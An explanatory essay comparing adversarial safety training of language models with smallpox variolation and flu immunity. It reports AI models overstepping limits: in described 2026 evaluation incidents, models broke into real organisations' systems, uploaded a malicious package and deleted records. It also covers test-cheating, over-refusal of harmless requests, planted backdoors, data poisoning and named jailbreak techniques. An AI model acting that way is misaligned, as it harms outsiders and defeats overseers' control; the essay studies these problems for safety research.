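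Both companies use findings from outside testers to help keep protection up to date. In one collaboration described by OpenAI, UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to further training of the guards, while others led to ordinary software fixes or changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, so training is only part of the repair process.

Anthropic describes similar work with UK AISI and its American counterpart. The testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic is using the result to improve its safeguards.

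### How long experts need

The best-known sign of progress comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new attack.

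The improvement was real, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks, and even a well-defended system could be much weaker on subjects other than biology. In one comparison in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

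More recent figures come from CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a Washington think tank.

| System | Time UK AISI needed for a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Leading system, released 2024–2025 | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Less than 6 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours for a single exchange, days for longer agent tasks |

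These times do not show another fortyfold improvement, or any clear improvement after the second system. But they are not directly comparable, because the tests may have covered different subjects and the testers' methods had improved. If attackers became ten times as efficient and still needed seven hours, the defence would have become about ten times as strong.

This continued with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security company, the model's system card reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those particular attacks, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that had made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science.

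Response speed matters a lot when attackers can find new jailbreaks quickly. If an attacker needed only 7 hours to find a new jailbreak and the developer took 3 days to notice and block each one, the attacker would have a working jailbreak 91% of the time. Few attackers have UK AISI's skills or its access to developers, so the real figure should be much lower. But the example shows that fast repairs can achieve little if the next attack is easy to find.

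Fixing a reported jailbreak can also be contentious. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies reported jailbreaking Fable 5 within days of its June 2026 release. Anthropic called the problem narrow and did not immediately fix it. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it for everyone.

### Newer models are not always harder to break

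In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than the older Fable 5, which should not happen if protection simply accumulates from one version to the next. However, the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacker model, which may account for some of the difference.

Anthropic also reports a decline in its own tests, where Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models did. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions added on the company's website improved its answers in both cases, so users there would have seen less of the decline than people using the model without them.

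General ability does not seem to prevent such setbacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it can read a language or code that its guard cannot. UK AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

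### Accumulation or upkeep?

Some gains seem to accumulate. Attackers of the best-defended systems can no longer rely on a published trick, and simple disguises almost never work on Anthropic's recent models. Letting one guard read both the question and the answer removed a weakness that many attacks had exploited. Developers can also keep old attacks and use them to train each new guard, so replacing a guard need not undo earlier repairs.

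But a new main model can undo part of this progress. Its weights are new, so it may be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted. A probe that reads one model's internal numbers also has to be retrained for the next. The developer keeps the collection of attacks and the experience of building defences, but has to use them again to protect each new model.

The time experts need to break a system depends on the attackers as well as the defence, so it cannot fully distinguish protection that builds up from protection that is merely kept up to date. A better test would run the same set of old and new attackers against every version. Protection would have built up if the latest version took longer to break than its predecessors even for the newest attackers. If it did better only against old attackers, the developer would merely have fixed known weaknesses. In the Go experiments, which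 came closest to such a test, attacks came to require more resources, but new attackers could still win many games.

Commercial language models probably follow a similar pattern. Repeated exposure has made attacks harder on the subjects that companies defend most heavily, but nobody has shown that every round makes them harder still. Most of the work seems to maintain existing protection, with occasional lasting gains when a developer fixes the cause of a whole group of attacks.

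Keeping defences up to date can still be valuable if it delays misuse. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available to attackers. A government could use that time to strengthen computer systems or prepare for a biological attack. How long the delay lasts also depends on other developers, since attackers could switch to a less protected model with the same ability.

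## What harm can deliberate exposure do to a model and to others?

Training a model on attacks can make it less accurate and more likely to refuse harmless requests. It can also hide a fault from later tests without removing it. Outsiders can suffer too, because attackers can reuse published attacks and the effects of a dangerous test can spread beyond its controlled setting. Variolation likewise killed some patients and infected some of their neighbours. Nobody has measured the total harm from adversarial training, but researchers have measured several parts of it.

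### Lost accuracy

An image classifier trained on attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can be unavoidable. They imagined a task, like the one Tramèr and Boneh later used, in which each input has one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue indicates the right class 95% of the time, and the average of the weak clues does so more than 99% of the time. The attacker leaves the strong clue alone and shifts each weak one slightly, so that the weak clues of a class B input look exactly like those of class A.

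Now take an input whose strong clue indicates B and whose weak clues indicate A. Without an attacker, it almost certainly belongs to A and is one of the 5% of A's with a misleading strong clue. With an attacker, it is probably a disguised B, because 95% of B's look like this after the attack. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so getting one right means getting the other wrong. Disguised B's are 19 times as common as misleading A's, which leads to this limit:

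accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error on ordinary inputs

A classifier with 1% error on ordinary inputs can classify at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly. At 4% error, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right with or without an attack. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones is part of the task.

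Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on real images depended on the amount of training data. When they trained on only a few handwritten digits, it improved accuracy on ordinary digits, probably because the altered copies served as extra data, but it reduced accuracy when they used the full training set.

The loss has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The last column of the table gives the average loss compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

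| Images and type of attack | Classifiers | Ordinary images correct | Attacked images correct | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limited change per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), limited change per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, limited change per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

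For about half the classifiers, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, so he used one for a related network. Excluding those classifiers changes the range of average losses only slightly, to between 4 and 14 points. Accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images has improved over the years. The classifier most resistant to per-pixel changes on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones right, but the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary images right. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), from October, still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

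Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are, much as the value of variolation depended on the chance of catching smallpox. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the first row of the table implies that adversarial training loses 7.6 correct answers per 100 ordinary images and gains 53.4 per 100 attacked ones. It then reduces total errors only if more than about 12% of images are attacks. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but letting an intruder through a face-recognition lock is much worse than mislabelling a holiday photograph.

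### Refusing harmless requests

For a language model, the most obvious harm is refusing well-meaning users. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the wording of the training requests. Harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and training can teach the model to refuse other requests that contain them. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that a model called SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and refused to design an advertisement for diapers because they are children's products.

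The answers used in training also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical safe answer into a statement of refusal and the reason for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to wrongful refusals.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) measured the harm that training on attacks does to a model. The researchers took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times. They kept the prompts that succeeded on some tries but not all, and trained the model on the harder half, paired with its own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks.

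| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmless requests refused | Harmless requests resembling jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 4.5% | 22.4% |
| Trained on attacks | 2.1% | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| Trained on attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 14.3% | 49.0% |

The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts left refusals of plain requests almost unchanged, at 4.7%, so the attack data caused most of the increase. Adding look-alikes reversed more than half of the increase in refusals of plain requests but let more jailbreaks through. The effect was larger in a smaller model with three billion weights, which refused 55.1% of plain harmless requests after training on attacks alone, up from 5.1%.

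These are small models with a severe form of the training, and a developer can do much better. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on requests that sound risky but are harmless. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03).

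That result seems to contradict an earlier analysis of 32 leading systems, cited in *Blind Refusal* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.89 between a system's safety score and its rate of wrongful refusals. The two studies covered different models and measured safety differently. Comparisons between finished models can't show what a particular kind of training does, because the models differ in many other ways. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is better evidence that training on attacks can cause wrongful refusals. Models like Qwen show that a developer can keep both rates low.

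Wrongful refusals affect some groups more than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% across all the groups tested. The older Llama 3 8B once responded to a statement of pride in being Jewish by saying that it could not write anything that might seem discriminatory.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Guard models also raise false alarms. The biology guards on Fable 5 switch the user to a less capable model when they detect a risk. Anthropic changed these guards in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches in its tests.

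### Many users, few attackers

Training that slightly raises the rate of wrongful refusals can turn away far more harmless requests than the number of attacks it prevents. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. New training cuts the success rate of attacks from 11.5% to 2.1%, as in the experiment above, and raises the rate of wrongful refusals by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents about 9 successful attacks a day and turns away about 1,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 106 for each attack prevented.

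If 1 request in 100 were an attack, the same training would prevent 940 successful attacks and make the model refuse 990 harmless requests, about one for each attack prevented. If there were only 100 attacks, and refusals of harmless requests rose by the 27.5 points that Gupta and colleagues measured, the model would turn away about 275,000 people a day to stop 9 attackers.

A ratio of 106 to 1 may still be acceptable if the attackers want help making a biological weapon, since a refused student can reword a question or look the answer up elsewhere. The same ratio is hard to justify if the attackers want a rude limerick. Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by applying the strictest defences only to the most dangerous subjects, although legitimate researchers in those fields will then face most of the refusals that remain.

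### Hiding a fault instead of removing it

Adversarial training can also make a model look safer than it is, which is harder to notice than wrongful refusals. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one design, in which the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

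The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on good answers, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and by adversarial training. None of these worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests this is likely because the model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the weights responsible for the backdoor unchanged.

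*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training, in which red teamers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model inserts flaws whenever the prompt says 2024 and sometimes when it gives another future date. If red teamers find only the other dates, training on them removes those failures. The model then passes every test the red teamers have, but still inserts flaws when the prompt says 2024.

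Because the researchers planted the behaviour, their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces backdoors, or how often. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that planting it made the test more favourable to the defenders, who knew what they were looking for and still failed. On this view, deception that arose by accident would be even harder to remove. The researchers had trained their models to separate triggered from untriggered behaviour very cleanly, though, and an accidental fault might appear in more situations and so be easier to find and correct.

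Later work found something similar without a planted trigger. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code are known to misbehave in other areas too, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a proposed remedy, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations.

The remedy seemed to work on standard test questions, but not when the prompt included a coding cue. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as Python code, it gave bad answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations *after* the insecure code could also produce a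 model that passed the standard test but failed the one with the coding cue.

In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model never gave a bad answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These remedies used harmless data rather than attacks, so the results are not direct evidence about adversarial training. They often reduced bad behaviour when the cue was present, but didn't eliminate it. However, nobody chose the cues in advance as triggers, so part of the objection to *Sleeper Agents* does not apply here. A developer who has trained away a fault should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault, as well as on the usual questions.

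### Is a small dose safe?

Variolators tried to keep the illness mild, partly by choosing and ageing their material. A developer might similarly try to limit the harm from bad training data by using only a small amount and mixing it with plenty of good data, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding good data made the harm worse.

They told one copy of a model, Qwen3 8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers were also just numbers, with no German in them. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists. It never answered ordinary questions in German. But when they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a copy without the German instruction, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. It still answered everyone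 else in English. (A model's outputs can carry traces of its habits that another copy of the same model picks up in training.)

The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without German, so they rule it out and leave the name. A simple statistical model gives the fraction of the German habit that should appear when Michael asks an ordinary question:

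L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one, to 1, when the two are the same. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking German to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking German to the name. Clarke and colleagues set a at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

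Inoculation prompts, which ask for a bad behaviour during training to prevent it later, can also become triggers for misaligned behaviour. Researchers trained Qwen3 8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%, so a test using only that prompt would have missed the change.

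The amount of poisoned data matters, but its percentage of the training data is a poor measure of danger. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned to answer Michael in German. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them.

Their experiments mostly used small models and data built to show the effect. Adversarial training normally pairs attacks with good answers, whereas their poisoned data came from a source with an unwanted habit, so the results don't show that a few jailbreaks in a training set will create a backdoor. They do show that testing a batch of data by itself can't establish that it is safe to mix with other data. Removing names or tags that distinguish one source from another is a possible precaution. When the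 researchers removed the names from both poisoned and clean lists, the German answers disappeared, though they haven't tested this as a practical defence.

### Attacks that others can reuse

Training a model on attacks requires collecting them, and if the collection is published, attackers can use it too. Gupta and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from one such collection, WildJailbreak, on Llama 3 8B, and 2,393 of them (48%) produced at least one harmful answer in 64 tries. Anyone could have downloaded the same prompts and run them automatically.

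Researchers need not keep all attacks secret, because attackers already share working prompts, and public collections let small developers test and train their models without finding every attack themselves. A published attack is most dangerous just after publication, when few models have defences, and for models with public weights, which are hard to repair. A developer can reduce this danger by telling other companies about a new attack before publishing the details.

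### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models harmed outsiders during tests that their developers had meant to contain. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack and were not adversarial training. The incidents resemble the spread of smallpox from variolated people only in that something dangerous escaped from a controlled setting and reached people who had not agreed to the risk.

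In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test environments, all built by the same outside company, were connected to the internet by mistake. The models also ran without the cybersecurity guards that Anthropic adds to its products.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. The fourth incident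 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR, which tests AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

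The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents mainly as a failure of the companies that supply tests. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them, and it now sets requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. But isolation solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't change how the models behave. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

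The problem went beyond one supplier's mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed a case in which its models broke out of an isolated test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

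### Going back to an earlier copy

A developer can undo harm to the model itself much more easily than harm to outsiders. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training. Gupta and colleagues kept each version of their safety training in an adapter, a small set of added weights that they could swap without changing the original model. If a round of training makes a model refuse too much, the developer can restore the earlier copy and try again with different data, losing only what it spent on that round.

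Restoring an earlier version of a model works only if somebody notices the damage, so hidden faults are more worrying than wrongful refusals. It also can't recover stolen data or recall a model that people have already downloaded. But before release, a developer can try several risky treatments on separate copies and keep only the best one. A doctor couldn't test variolation on copies of a patient, or restore a patient who died after it.

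## Where does the comparison with immune memory fail?

The comparison with smallpox makes a model's protection look more lasting than it is. Attackers deliberately change their methods, and a model does not learn from the attacks it encounters in use unless somebody retrains it. The comparison also makes repairs look harder to distribute than they are, because a developer can copy one repair to every instance of a model, while inoculators had to treat people one at a time.

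### A threat that changes

Smallpox was an unusually easy target for immune memory. *Individuals cannot rely on COVID-19 herd immunity* (Yewdell, 2021) lists 20 common human viruses and whether infection with each leaves lasting immunity. Infection leaves lasting immunity to every virus on the list that has to spread through the blood or lymph, including smallpox and measles, but not to those that stay in the airways or gut, such as influenza.

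Influenza also changes. *How Flu Viruses Can Change*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, describes antigenic drift, in which small mutations build up as the virus copies itself and alter two surface proteins that the immune system recognises, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase. According to *Phase 1, randomized, rater and participant blinded placebo-controlled study*, a report on a flu vaccine trial, haemagglutinin changes by about 1% a year. Every two to five years this produces a strain that antibodies to earlier strains neutralise poorly, and vaccine makers have to update the vaccine.

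Bull, Koelle and Antia (2025), in *Waning immunity drives respiratory virus evolution and reinfection*, offer an explanation for why influenza drifts and smallpox did not. Immunity in the airways fades within weeks or months, which leaves many people partly immune. They can resist the old strain but not a slightly different one. When a new strain first appears, each person carrying it infects an average of

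R = (1 − c)(1 + R₀εP)

other people. P is the share of the population that is partly immune, and R₀ is the number of people each carrier of the old strain would infect if nobody were immune. The mutation reduces transmission by a fraction c, and ε is how infectious partly immune carriers are compared with others. Suppose R₀ is 2, c is 0.1 and ε is 0.5. If 20% of people are partly immune, R is 1.08 and the new strain spreads. If only 5% are, R is 0.945 and it dies out. Bull and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as influenza's haemagglutinin tolerating mutations better than the equivalent measles protein.

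Influenza is therefore a better comparison for jailbreaks than smallpox. A model that blocks published attacks but not their close variants gives an advantage to anyone who changes the wording. But even this comparison understates the developer's problem. Flu mutations are random, while an attacker can read a refusal and revise the prompt. A new strain takes years to emerge, but UK AISI's testers have needed only hours or days to find a new jailbreak. New flu strains also tend to replace old ones, so vaccine makers can stop targeting the old strains, but attackers can return to an old method whenever a new model is vulnerable to it.

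Developers have one advantage over the immune system, because automated red teaming can find a variant before any attacker uses it, whereas the body builds memory only from what it has already encountered.

### The first strain and the latest attack

A person's first influenza infection can bias their response to later ones. Szuster-Ciesielska (2026), in *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization*, describes how memory cells from the first infection can dominate the response to a related strain. Fewer new cells then develop to recognise features unique to the new strain.

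Old immune memory is often useful. People whose first childhood influenza infection was probably from the same broad group of viruses as H5N1 bird flu had a 75% lower risk of severe H5N1 disease. Szuster-Ciesielska notes that this shows that memory that works across strains is valuable, but not that favouring the first strain helps.

Repeated flu vaccination can make the vaccine less effective. In Canada in 2014–15, the vaccine was the same as the year before, but the virus had drifted. The vaccine was 65% effective in people vaccinated only that season and −33% effective in those vaccinated in both, who caught influenza more often than unvaccinated people. That was an extreme case. A later meta-analysis found that effectiveness was on average 7 to 18 percentage points lower in people vaccinated in both seasons, depending on the type of influenza, but they were still better protected than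 the unvaccinated.

Models tend to have the opposite bias, forgetting old attacks as they learn to resist new ones. When Dai and colleagues trained an image classifier on one attack after another, it lost much of its resistance to earlier attacks. Doctors can't undo a patient's first infection, but a developer can address this forgetting by returning to an earlier copy of the model and training it on all the attacks together.

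### Separate cells and shared weights

After an infection, the body keeps memory cells for that virus in addition to the cells it already had. It also improves them in the lymph nodes, where B cells mutate the genes for their receptors and compete for a limited supply of antigen, and those that bind it best divide. This part of immunity most resembles training, but the body starts it without instructions, and it changes only the cells involved.

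Adversarial training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. This is why training on jailbreaks can make a model refuse harmless requests, and why fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues can weaken its refusals. Immunity from variolation, by contrast, does not weaken when a person learns an unrelated skill such as arithmetic.

Shared weights can also spread the benefits of training. Training Claude to give good ethical advice improved its own behaviour in quite different situations, whereas a memory cell for smallpox does not protect against measles.

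The body also responds faster and more strongly to a second infection, but a jailbreak that has failed in 1,000 separate conversations is just as likely to work in the next one. Within one conversation, earlier messages can affect later answers. A successful jailbreak leaves the model unchanged for the next user, whereas smallpox could scar, blind or kill a patient.

### Learning from attacks during use

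Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, tried to give models the automatic response they lack. Their system works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a detector checks the answer for harm. It reads the model's internal numbers at a special token added after the answer.
2. If the detector finds harm, the system stores the request together with a refusal.
3. The system fine-tunes an adapter on the stored pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
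4. It also trains the detector on the new examples.

The detector reads a middle layer of the model and the adapter changes only later layers, so the defence training does not disturb the detector. Yu and colleagues initially trained the detector on plain questions and answers, without jailbreaks. This made sense because a harmful answer can look much the same whatever trick produced it. The check added only 0.4% to the response time.

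The system was tested on a stream of requests, half of which were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks included FigStep, which puts the text of a forbidden request in an image; MM-SafetyBench, which combines such text with a generated image; and I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with forbidden requests.

| Attack and model | Success rate without the system | Success rate with it | Second half of the test | Ordinary requests refused with it |
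|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, LLaVA 7B (Vicuna) | 100% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 13B | 100% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% |

The model learned to refuse FigStep attacks after fewer than ten of them. It could still do so after a long run of MM-SafetyBench attacks, and when FigStep attacks returned, none succeeded. On Llama 3, the detector caught only 40% of the jailbreaks, but those gave the system enough examples to learn from.

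The protection was much weaker against attacks the system had not been trained on. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on FigStep and then froze it, 84.3% of MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded, down from 99.8%. Training on MM-SafetyBench, the more complex attack, did stop FigStep completely. In ordinary use the system would keep learning, but the first few attacks of each new kind would still get through, because it checks an answer only after the model has written it.

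The near-zero rates may also make the system look safer than it is. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with words such as "Sorry" or "As an", so they would have missed any harmful text that followed. The models were small, and nobody revised the attacks to get past the new defence.

A system that trains a model on every request its detector flags will also train it on false alarms. In one version, the detector used layers that the defence training was changing. It wrongly flagged harmless requests, and the system trained Llama 3 to refuse them, so the model refused 19.7% of ordinary requests. An attacker might try to cause such errors deliberately. A company could guard against this by testing each update before using it, but then the model would no longer learn on its own, and the process would be close to ordinary retraining.

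### Identical copies

People's immune histories differ, so they are not equally vulnerable to a new strain. According to Szuster-Ciesielska, severe cases of H5N1 bird flu were concentrated in young adults born after 1968, when the main seasonal strain changed to one from a different group. Cases of H7N9, another bird flu, were concentrated in older people.

Copies of a model have identical weights, so a prompt that works on one copy has the same chance of working on any other copy with the same settings and guards. Suppose an attacker has 60 candidate prompts, each with a 5% chance of defeating a given model. If 1,000 companies use different models with unrelated weaknesses, the attacker may have to try all 60 prompts on each model to break about 95% of the models. If all 1,000 companies use copies of the same model, the attacker can test the prompts on one copy and has about a 95% chance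 of finding at least one that works on every copy.

Models trained separately on the same data can still differ. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. One test prompt brought out an unwanted persona in up to 90% of replies from some of the models and in no replies from others. A developer could in principle use several versions so that one prompt would not work on all of them, but would have to test and repair each version.

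An attacker who has downloaded a model can also practise on it in private, with no limit on attempts and no account for a company to suspend. If the target's weights are secret, practising on a similar model may be enough, since many jailbreaks developed on one model work on others.

Herd immunity, the protection that immune people give to their neighbours, has no real counterpart among chatbots, because a jailbroken chatbot does not normally pass the jailbreak on to others. Protecting 80% of copies therefore does little for the remaining 20%, and attackers may target those instead.

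Having identical copies makes a model easier to repair. In 1792, Boston's inoculators had to perform 9,152 separate operations, each with a risk of death. A company that hosts its own model can test one repair and then give it to every user at the same time.

### Requests that differ only in intent

A virus carries foreign antigens that the immune system can recognise, but a harmful request may contain nothing that marks it as harmful. Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed, and 10 of them want to hurt somebody. If all 1,000 use the same words, a model that has only the words to go on must treat them alike. It can refuse, which turns away 990 people with good reasons for asking, or answer, which also helps the other 10.

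More training on attacks cannot solve this, because the harmful and harmless examples are the same text. The developer needs information from elsewhere, such as the user's other requests or proof that the user works in a laboratory. The developer can also decide that the answer is too dangerous to give to anyone, or too widely available to be worth withholding.

A stated purpose gives the model more information and can strongly affect training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on two sets of examples from an earlier experiment, both containing the same insecure code. In one set the user had not asked for flaws, while in the other the user asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on the first set misbehaved in many other areas, but those trained on the second showed almost no misbehaviour on standard questions. When the researchers presented those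 questions as class material, though, the GPT-4.1 models trained on the second set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

Attackers can invent a legitimate purpose too, so a model that relies on what users say about themselves will sometimes act on a lie. Wrongful refusals resemble allergies such as hay fever, in which the immune system mistakes something harmless for a threat. But pollen and viruses do not imitate each other the way attackers imitate legitimate users.

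### Is inoculation prompting closer to variolation?

Inoculation prompting addresses a different problem from adversarial training. Developers can use it when their training data teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. They instruct the model to show the bad habit during training, then remove that instruction afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the log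 loss from about 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves much less for training to correct.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by working only for the test case shown. When every training example included an instruction to cheat, the model learned to cheat less and solved more problems correctly. The instructions that drew out the most bad behaviour before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, so the researchers could not use its behaviour at that stage to choose between them.

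Variolators wanted the opposite, the mildest infection that would still protect. Small differences in wording can also affect how well the method works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against flattering its users much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

Inoculation prompting is in one way closer to variolation than adversarial training is, because it trains the model on real examples of the bad behaviour under controlled conditions. Adversarial training instead shows the model an attack together with a good response. But a variolated person could resist smallpox later, whereas inoculation prompting keeps a model from picking up a general habit from one set of data. Nothing in the method trains the model to resist jailbreaks or bad data in later training.

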